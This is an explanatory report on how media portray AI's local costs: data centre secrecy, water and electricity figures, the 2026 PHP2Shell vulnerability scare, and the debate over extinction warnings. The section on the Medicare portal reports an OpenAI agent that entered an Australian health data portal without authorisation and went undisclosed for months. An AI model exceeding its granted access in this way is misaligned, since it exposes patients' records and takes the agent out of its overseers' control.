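In 2023 the city of El Paso, Texas, made an agreement with Wurldwide LLC, a holding company for Meta, which planned to spend $800 million on a data centre. No local journalist noticed the deal at the time, according to *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review report. The company received 35 years of tax abatements, though Diego Mendoza-Moyers, who covers energy for the non-profit El Paso Matters, remembers a general understanding that it would pay taxes. By spring 2026 the city was receiving legal advice that breaking the contract might cost more than $1 billion.

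Secrecy made the story hard to find. CJR cites a study of 31 data centres in Virginia, at least 25 of which had used non-disclosure agreements with local governments. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, across the state line from El Paso, developers used the name of a little-known company, BorderPlex Digital Assets, to announce a site now called Project Jupiter. The announcement did not mention OpenAI or Oracle, which were behind the project, so the first article in the *Las Cruces Sun-News* didn't either. The plan grew from $5 billion to $165 billion.

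Much of what residents know about Project Jupiter comes from Heath Haussamen, an independent journalist who obtained documents through public records requests. Haussamen told CJR it was "a fact" that some big companies look for places with little local news because they face less scrutiny there. CJR offers no direct evidence of this motive, and cheap land and eager officials could lead companies to the same places. Either way, residents learn the terms too late to object. Haussamen tells readers that he is married to a state representative who supports the project. By contrast, the reporter Joshua Bowling could not establish who ran Elevate New Mexico, a group that placed front-page advertisements for Project Jupiter in three newspapers.

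The reporters nearest to these projects don't think the environment is the main story. Mendoza-Moyers calculated that Meta's expected water use was less than half a percent of El Paso's. He sees large companies with expensive lawyers out-negotiating local officials who are desperate for investment. A reporter who looks only for a water shortage could miss the 35 years of tax relief.

### What do opponents object to?

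In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied 798 Reddit posts about data centres and their 102,328 comments. Most of the posts date from 2025 and January 2026. Two engineers agreed on rules for deciding whether a post was for or against data centres and labelled 300 posts by hand. The researchers then tested four AI models on those posts and used the best, DeepSeek v3.1, to label the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model averaged 0.66 with the engineers, who scored 0.79 with each other.

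The model labelled 31% of posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and 57% as taking no position. Posts against them drew about 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour. The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by the explanations the model had generated for its labels.

| Main theme of opposing posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources, chiefly water and electricity | 104 | 42.8% |
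| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, such as calls for a national pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Accountability: who benefits and who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
| Not assigned | 5 | 2.1% |

Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause construction attracted the most votes and comments, although political opposition accounted for only about one in eight opposing posts. Someone who saw only the most popular posts would greatly overestimate how political the opposition was.

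One labelling rule probably inflated the share for scarce resources. The model had to count any post expressing concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, so someone who supported a project but worried about its water use could be counted as an opponent. The supportive posts are even less reliable. Koyama and colleagues could use only 12 of the 96, because the rest had no clear theme or the model seemed to have misread them. They also caution that Reddit users don't represent the communities affected. The study is better evidence of which arguments circulate online than of what people living near a data centre site think.

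Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 US adults conducted from 20 to 26 January 2026.

| Effect of data centres on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
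| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 12% | 27% |

The people missing from each row are mostly the quarter of adults who had heard nothing about data centres. About half of those who had heard of them thought they were bad for home energy costs. Democrats were more critical than Republicans, by 19 points on the environment but only 11 on energy costs. That smaller gap may be why energy bills became a useful campaign subject in both Democratic and Republican areas.

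People who had heard a lot about data centres were also more negative. Two-thirds of them thought data centres were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have persuaded them, but people who live near a disputed project are also likely to hear more about it and have more to lose.

### A figure that was a thousand times too high

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which also tells the stories of data workers, describes residents of Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago in Chile, fighting a proposed Google data centre. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's entire population of about 88,000. The calculation had three steps:

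1. Google told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year.
2. A government document put residential water use in Cerrillos in 2019 at about 5.1 million litres.
3. Dividing one by the other gives 1,045.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed that the figure for the town was impossible because it would leave each resident with less than a fifth of a litre a day for all uses. The document had labelled cubic metres as litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. With the right unit, residents used about 5.1 billion litres, or 159 litres each a day, and the ratio falls from 1,045 to 1.045. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao thanked Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, for raising the problem. Hao (2025) published a corrected sentence on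 her website, which says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

The argument continued after the correction because 169 litres a second was the most Google would be allowed to take. Masley points to a Google site in Oregon that had the same limit and used about a fifth of it. At that rate, the Chilean data centre would use about a fifth as much water as the residents of Cerrillos. Masley also prefers to compare the data centre with the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people. It would use nearly 10% of that system's supply at the permitted maximum and 2% at a fifth of that maximum. Masley allows for slightly higher use and estimates 3%.

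Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed way to discount it for a building that doesn't exist yet, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked to increase its permitted use at three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%. Both comparisons are defensible if readers know which one they are reading. "Could use" is correct for a permit, but many readers will take it as a forecast.

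In her review of *The AI Doc*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited a factor of 4,500, which combines the unit error with Masley's estimate of how little of the permit Google would use. Hao corrected the unit error but did not accept Masley's estimate.

Hao also corrected the book's global forecast that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, changing "consume" to "use". The study behind the forecast had estimated withdrawals, meaning all the water taken from a source, much of which power stations return after using it for cooling. Consumption, the part that evaporates, was about a tenth of that.

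### The same water, three impressions

Meta's data centre in El Paso may use about 400,000 gallons of water a day, according to the estimate Mendoza-Moyers obtained from the city's water utility. A reporter could make this amount seem trivial or alarming without saying anything inaccurate.

| How a reporter might put it | Result |
|---|---|
| As a share of all the fresh water the United States consumes | 0.0003% |
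| Per AI query, if each takes 4 millilitres | Less than a teaspoon |
| As a share of El Paso's supply of 110 million gallons a day | 0.4% |
| As a share of an imaginary town's supply of 1 million gallons a day | 40% |

The national total comes from an article by Masley that Willison (2025) quotes. The article puts American consumption at about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day, of which all data centres used about 0.2% in 2023. These figures help someone judge whether data centres threaten the nation's water, but they do not help a family whose well has run dry. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley accepts that individual data centres can sometimes strain local systems, as other industries do.

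A figure for water use per query mainly helps users who feel guilty about using a chatbot. Neighbours can't use it to work out how much water a data centre takes unless they also know how many queries the building handles. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates range from under 4 millilitres per query to more than 200. The same 400,000 gallons from the town's supply would cover about 380 million queries a day at 4 millilitres each, but only 7.6 million at 200 millilitres.

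Water use as a share of local supply comes closest to what residents need to know, but an average can hide the days of highest use. Data centres use the most water in hot weather, when other customers do too. Akinade and colleagues therefore calculated the water a data centre evaporates on its peak day as a percentage of the most its utility can deliver in a day. Across ten American sites, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 134%. At the top of that range, the data centre would need more water than the utility could deliver to all its customers combined.

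Local costs vary so widely that evidence from one place is a poor guide to another. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, objects to using a study of Northern Virginia as a general argument against data centres elsewhere. It also criticises the study for measuring noise with a phone app whose makers say it is unsuitable for checking compliance with noise limits.

Water figures can also go out of date quickly. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) follows a planned campus in Yorkville, Illinois, whose developers first expected to use 500,000 gallons a day, then 310,000, then 350,000, and finally 42,500 after a switch to closed-loop air cooling. Newspapers could have reported any of these figures accurately, but all four were projections. In DeKalb, also in Illinois, the city caps Meta's data centre at 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself, so officials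 can check whether the company stays within the limit.

### Who put up the electricity bill?

*Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, April 2026) suggested that data centres could be a tipping point in the American midterm elections. After the vote, *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) reported that voters had made their power bills a ballot issue and that this had affected the AI industry. Local governments had already imposed 603 restrictions on data centres between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026). OK Energy Today's *Findings of a data center study* (2026) reported that nearly 10% of local government meetings had discussed data centres since March 2026, compared with less than 1% in early 2023.

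Campaigners say that data centres raise household bills, while the industry says they can lower them. Either can be true. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 500 million kilowatt-hours at the same price as everyone else.

| Extra yearly cost of serving the data centre | Total cost | Price per kilowatt-hour | Change for a home using 10,000 a year |
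|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $120 million | 8 cents | $200 less |
| $80 million | $180 million | 12 cents | $200 more |

A new data centre lowers electricity bills if each additional kilowatt-hour costs less to supply than the old average, and raises them if it costs more. A large new customer helps pay for the existing grid when there is spare capacity, but if the utility has to build new lines and power stations, households may pay for part of them unless regulators set a separate rate for the data centre.

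There is evidence that costs are rising in some places. Berger cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale electricity near major clusters of data centres cost up to 267% more for a single month than it had five years earlier, though wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, approved $11.8 billion of new transmission projects, and data centres are the largest beneficiaries. That is about $176 before interest for each of the region's 67 million people, though they would not pay it all at once. Trump's pledge that companies would provide their own power does little to reduce this amount, because households would still share the cost of the lines.

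People can easily blame a data centre for price rises it didn't cause, as happened in El Paso. A local organiser told CJR that utility prices had gone up since the Meta deal. They had, but Mendoza-Moyers explained on his podcast that the increase came from decisions the electricity company made four or five years earlier. The data centre wasn't running yet. It could still raise bills in future, because Meta would pay for a new power plant for only the first one to five years. The cost would then spread to other customers if the state regulator agreed.

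Data centres are easier to campaign against than transmission charges because voters can see them and officials can refuse them. Refusing a data centre may prevent future increases in charges, but it won't reverse earlier increases.

Data centres can also strain the grid in a way that doesn't appear on anyone's bill. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a power line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 that triggered safeguards at many data centres, switching them to their backup systems at once. Demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 1.5 gigawatts. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3 gigawatts. Such a sudden drop can push voltage too high and threaten everyone's supply, though protection systems and operators prevented a wider blackout.

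### Who gets the jobs and the tax?

The case for a data centre is strongest in a place that has lost its industry. El Paso once had a huge garment trade, and Mendoza-Moyers says the city is "always so desperate for any industry not to pass us over". A large building that pays full property tax can support schools for years while adding few pupils. Construction also brings temporary work. In New Mexico, lawmakers who support Project Jupiter wrote about Hugo, a construction worker who wants better pay and a chance to stay near his ageing parents.

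Whether someone like Hugo benefits depends on whom the companies hire. Haussamen reported that they had promised 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs within three years of opening, and expected to employ 2,500 people during construction. Oracle later told CJR to expect 4,000 construction jobs and more than 1,500 permanent ones. Oracle's figure for permanent jobs includes jobs "in the community", so it may count people who work for other businesses. One of the first contractors, brought in to level the ground, came from Kansas.

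Data centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. In El Paso, Meta first promised 50 jobs and later 300, while its planned investment rose to $10 billion, or about $33 million per job. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* describes local gains from jobs and taxes as typically slim. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tech Industry Spends Millions To Repair Data Centers' Image Problem* cites a study from nine years earlier by Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, which found that developers received well over $1 million in state subsidies for each permanent job. The article also reports that an industry-backed group spent at least $700,000 in one year on digital marketing in Virginia, promoting data centres as a source of local jobs.

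A town may still benefit from a project that receives a tax exemption, since even a reduced payment can be more than it would have collected from an empty field. But residents can judge this only if they know what the company would have paid without the exemption, what new pipes and power lines will cost, and whether the company would have come anyway. Koyama and colleagues suggest that governments publish incentive agreements before giving final approval, while residents can still persuade them to say no.

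## How is the vulnerability of power, hospitals and networks to AI portrayed?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure endangers daily life, such as power, water, hospitals and communications. Nearly everyone depends on it, so its failure would affect more people than a noisy data centre does. Popular accounts connect AI to such failures in three ways, and each suggests a different culprit.

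| What happens | Who seems responsible | What a reporter could also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to break into a system | The attackers | Why was the system still open to attack? |
| An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, enters a system by mistake | The company that built or ran the agent | Whose records did the system hold, and when did those people hear? |
| A service stops because the AI or data centre behind it has stopped | Often nobody | Did the service keep another way of working? |

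### The alarm of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody knew how to exploit them. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over servers that run PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a small group kept this secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed about 200 files.

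The secret leaked on 20 October, the day before the planned release. Forum posts gave the two flaws the highest severity score, 10, when the real score was 9.2, and Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The next morning a software supplier, Chainguard, released the fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. ericlbarnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

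Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once and to consider going offline if they couldn't. McElroy (2026) reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the government had ordered dozens of official websites offline. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*, a digest of a BBC story, reported that Finland had shut its public government web services.

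The headline of Eadicicco and Ziady's *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (2026) gave the flaw's reach as "70% of the internet". Roughly that share of websites use PHP, but far fewer closed or were broken into. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, and government agencies and the maintainers of PHP issued the warnings, but the headline of LADbible's *Websites plunge into darkness following AI warning amid global internet chaos* (2026) could suggest that AI was the threat or had issued the warning.

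Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, as likening the flaws to "an unexploded bomb" and saying she had never seen such a dramatic response to a cyber event that hadn't happened.

Taking a website offline as a precaution can also harm the people who use it. Suppose that closing a benefits website for a day costs 1,000 claimants $10 each in delays and phone calls, or $10,000 in total, and that a break-in would cost them $1 million. Closing the site is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. Nobody could estimate that chance on 21 October, so caution was reasonable. But the claimants bear the $10,000 cost whether or not an attack comes, and someone who needs an emergency payment that afternoon loses much more than $10. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* organised its coverage around the biggest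 names, from Wikipedia to the Internet Archive, although most people can wait a day for an encyclopaedia.

### Did the attack come?

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. These figures include failed attempts, and officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed.

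Some headlines did not make this distinction. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release, against a decoy server it runs to attract attackers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) both put the early activity in their headlines. Amazon, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether the attempts it had seen would have worked on real systems.

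The first confirmed success, on 24 October, was also against a decoy. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* summed up the position late that month. Real victims soon appeared, though in small numbers. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported on 29 October that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks, and that another, Dream, had found 24 firewalls that a suspected Chinese attacker had breached. (The title of Dream's own report gives 25 servers.)

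The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and finished with 240 targets. The attacker concentrated on two of the 24 breached firewalls, which seemed to belong to a body affiliated with the US government, and on the other 22 only left a way to get back in. Dream also found traces of American and Chinese AI tools. In a separate case, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) described a break-in at a European government body, again with signs that the attackers had used AI agents. AI had therefore helped both the researchers who found the flaws and some of the people who exploited them.

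In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". A warning that works can look like a false alarm, because people who act on it prevent the damage. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist, thought luck had played a large part, since the flaws were very hard to exploit. But he hoped the hype had helped technical staff get support for urgent repairs.

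Luck, in this sense, seems to explain more than the repairs do. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update two weeks after the release. Kaspersky sells security software and may have reason to overstate the figure, but even a much smaller number would have given attackers plenty of targets, and only dozens of real break-ins had been reported. If prompt updating had been the main protection, far more of the servers without the update should have been broken into. The true number of victims may be higher, though, because an attacker who only prepares a way back in may go unnoticed for months.

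### Who could update quickly?

Customers of attentive hosting companies had little to do. Jadin (2026) explains in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that Reclaim Hosting updated all its shared and managed sites within a day and moved managed sites off older versions of PHP. DreamHost, a larger host, updated its whole network. But customers who ran PHP on Reclaim's cloud service had to install the new version themselves, which requires technical knowledge. InfoQ reported that operators elsewhere spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

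Many small businesses don't employ anyone who could answer those questions. In *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, Heaton (2026), writing from a consultancy in Sheffield, told them what to ask their hosting company. Three days later, Heaton added that an update on 22 October didn't prove a site was safe, because attackers might have got in during the previous week. An owner without technical staff would have to pay someone to check.

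Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that the PHP project patched version 8.2 and later, but not 8.1 or earlier. *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026), published by a hosting company, cites a 28 October scan that found 2,650,830 servers reporting version 7.4 and 796,916 reporting 8.2. The scan doesn't show how many of the servers on older versions were vulnerable, because some operating-system suppliers patch old versions themselves and some servers don't report their version. Owners who don't get a patch from their supplier have to upgrade PHP, which can break older websites.

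PHP also runs in devices that few people think of as websites. Sanabria mentions 12-year-old home routers and network storage, and considers them low risk as long as strangers on the internet can't reach them. Greig quotes an expert who recommends replacing devices that their makers no longer support. A large company can order replacements the same day, but a small clinic may have to wait for next year's budget.

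Coverage mentioned these owners, but mostly in publications they were unlikely to read. Arghire reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that many servers ran outdated PHP, and Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* treated unsupported versions as a main part of the problem. Popular headlines featured global shutdowns and famous names. A clinic manager who saw only those headlines might have worried about Wikipedia without asking who updates the clinic's own appointment page.

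The places with the most reported break-ins may not suffer the most. Dream's attacker chose targets in four wealthy economies, which raised their exposure. An organisation in a poorer country might be less attractive to a spy but take far longer to recover from an ordinary criminal attack. The Brazilian pandemic studies found a similar split. Censys tracks updates by country and version, so a reporter could check whether owners in poorer countries updated more slowly.

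### A steady share of a doubled total

In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's total had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck credited most of the rise to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which sounds reassuring. With round numbers, and the 2025 total at half the new one, the arithmetic is less so:

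| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Flaws exploited, at 1.4% | 700 | 1,400 |
| Flaws not exploited | 49,300 | 98,600 |

The share is the same in both years, but attackers have twice as many usable flaws. The bottom row also matters because nobody knows in advance which flaws will turn out to be harmless. A hospital's only technician has to check twice as many warnings against the hospital's equipment without twice the hours.

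These figures count flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw might affect anything from a dozen laboratory instruments to most of the web. The 1.4% for 2026 could rise, since attackers may not start using some of this year's flaws until next year.

Finding software flaws is useful only if someone fixes them. Through a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups early use of a model that is good at finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public record of the results. The record listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

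Some repairs may not be recorded yet, and recently reported flaws haven't been neglected. The 1.4% also can't be applied to the 4,866 to predict 68 attacks, because that share comes from publicly recorded flaws and attackers may not know about private reports. Clearing the backlog would still take a lot of work, because a maintainer has to read each report, reproduce the fault, write a repair and test it. At one working day per flaw, 4,866 flaws would keep one person busy for about 19 years. The work is spread across many projects, but some have almost no staff. Tom's Hardware reports that PHP, which most of the web depends on, has one full-time employee.

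### Who hears first?

For the ten weeks before the PHP release, only a few people could prepare. There was a good reason for this, since a public warning without a fix would have shown attackers where to look and given most owners nothing to install. But whoever picks the members of such a group also decides who will be ready on release day.

Companies can also sell early warning. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber published details of a serious flaw in WordPress that one of its researchers had found. It had given its customers a warning and temporary protections two days earlier. WordPress then sent automatic updates to a large proportion of sites, but millions remained vulnerable. Searchlight's customers arguably pay for research that ends up protecting everyone, but a charity with a WordPress site had two days less to prepare than a company that could afford a subscription.

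Early access to strong AI models that find software flaws helps banks more than it helps the volunteers who maintain free software. Banks have engineers who can repair the flaws, while volunteers have to make the repairs in their spare time. Giving volunteers access therefore helps much less than giving them access and paying for the repairs. Companies that build products on free software have the most obvious reason to pay, since they benefit from the volunteers' work every day.

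Small utilities and rural hospitals face a harder choice than website owners because they can't go offline. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic legal requirements on security and emergency planning. Some still used default passwords. An attacker wouldn't need a powerful AI model to get into such a system, so a story about superhuman hacking would mislead the utility's customers about what security improvements to ask for.

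Cyberattacks on hospitals can harm patients. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, examines ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money. It found that American hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and that patients already in the hospital became more likely to die. The findings show what a successful AI-assisted attack could do to patients, although these attacks were not a test of AI. A city ambulance can usually divert to another hospital nearby, but in a rural county the next emergency room may be an hour away.

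### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because the second is about how the company behaved, not how much damage the agent did.

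Information Age's headline, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, presents a dispute between a country and a company. It identifies OpenAI as responsible more clearly than the PHP headlines identified anyone. This is fair, because OpenAI decides what its agents can do and how closely people watch them. The headline refers to patients only indirectly, by naming Medicare, the scheme that insures them.

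A patient would want to know whether the portal held their details, whether the agent read or copied them, and whether anyone else could see them now. "Minor" describes the incident as a whole, like the average loss in the town of 100 people, so a patient can't learn any of this from it. The exposure of a single diagnosis could be serious for one person even if the breach was small.

The delay also looks worse than the secrecy over PHP. Keeping quiet about an unrepaired flaw protects a system's users, so there was a case for not announcing the Medicare problem to the public in June. That argument doesn't justify failing to tell the government privately. For about three months, neither officials nor patients knew about the problem, so officials couldn't examine the portal, look for other intruders or decide whether to warn anyone, and patients couldn't press them to.

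Unlike a criminal, an AI agent that enters a health system's portal by accident probably won't sell what it finds. But if an agent could get in without anyone intending it, someone trying to break in might have succeeded too. A reporter could therefore treat such an incident as evidence about the health system's defences as well as about the AI company. Stories that focus on the rogue agent, or on punishing its owner, may leave out the portal's security.

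### Sudden collapse and slow repair

In fiction, these systems tend to fail together. In Sam Esmail's film *Leave the World Behind* (2023), phones, television and navigation fail almost at once while a family from New York stays in a rented house on Long Island. Nobody can find out what is happening or call for help, and rich and poor seem equally lost. The film still shows some inequality, because one neighbour has stockpiled supplies and another household has built a bunker.

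E. M. Forster imagined a slower failure in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground and depend on a global machine for everything. The music develops odd noises, the bathwater begins to smell, and beds fail to appear when called. People complain, then get used to each fault. Finally the authorities admit that the repair apparatus itself needs repair. The Machine eventually stops everywhere, as in later disaster stories, but Forster's account of neglected maintenance is closer to the condition of a project like PHP.

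Real outages usually leave most things working. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world because many large organisations relied on CrowdStrike. Technicians often had to fix the computers one at a time. Money and size didn't guarantee a fast recovery. Delta, one of the largest American airlines, took days longer to recover than its main rivals.

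AI could create the same kind of dependence. If hundreds of hospitals used one company's AI to write up patients' notes, a fault at that company could affect all of them in a morning. Hospitals that had kept their medical secretaries could carry on, while those that had replaced them might have to cancel appointments. These hospitals would have saved money on the jobs, but their patients would bear part of the risk. This could happen without a hacker or a rogue AI, which may be why this story attracts less attention than the other two.

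Some people also wait longer than others for engineers to restore a service. Suppose a storm or a cyberattack damages three power lines, which serve 900, 90 and 10 homes, and one crew can repair one line a day. Most utilities put emergencies and essential sites first, then the repairs that reconnect the most customers, so the 10 homes would usually wait until the third day.

| Order of repair | Total home-days without power | Wait for the 900 homes | Wait for the 10 homes |
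|---|---|---|---|
| Largest line first | 1,110 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Smallest line first | 2,890 | 3 days | 1 day |

The usual order is better for the community as a whole, but it puts the same ten homes last after every failure, and these are likely to be the remote ones. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, Miguel Román and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night to track the return of power. They found blackouts of more than 120 days in 41% of rural municipalities and 29% of urban ones.

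If someone in the ten homes relies on an electric oxygen machine, three days without power could be fatal. The utility could repair that line first and then return to the usual order, but this would add 970 home-days to the total. Lending the household a battery or a generator would protect the patient without making anyone else wait, if the utility knew about the machine before the power went out.

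## Do these accounts change what people worry about?

Popular accounts of AI show some victims more often than others, but audiences may not adopt the same priorities. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people headlines, questioning them before and after a talk, following them through a year of news and asking them to choose between messages. The fiercest dispute has been about whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about the people AI already harms.

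### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes its main charges in a reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

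Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make the case at greater length. They start with a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the world is ending and starts a stampede. In their view, existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from immediate threats and from whether AI's risks and benefits are shared fairly. They ask who benefits from this focus on existential risk. Many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, who profit from AI, and from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and often worries about the far future. Neither group is very diverse, and Jecker and colleagues fear that already disadvantaged people will lose out.

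The distraction hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first are that attention is limited and that stories about extinction draw some of it away from immediate harms. The others are that people then worry less about those harms, governments do less about them, and AI companies escape rules that would have cost them money. Jecker and colleagues argue for these claims from ethics and from the make-up of the industry, but they don't measure where attention goes.

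Price replies with a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be, very roughly, no higher than that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Anyone who dismisses the danger would need to be at least that sure it won't happen, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* could have had the expertise to be that confident.

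This is a good answer to the editors' dismissal of the risk, but not to the charge of distraction. A risk can deserve serious attention even if newspaper stories about it displace stories about something else. On distraction, Price says only that people should care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. Jecker and colleagues similarly recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, so most of the remaining dispute is factual.

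### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested the claim about public worry. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

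One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated "capability", or how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the problem occurring within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In Study 3 participants rated all three. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the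 ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
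| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The three studies had 69 hypotheses in total, so three or four would probably pass that test by luck, and the adjusted values allow for this.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm were also increases, but only one clearly exceeded chance. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

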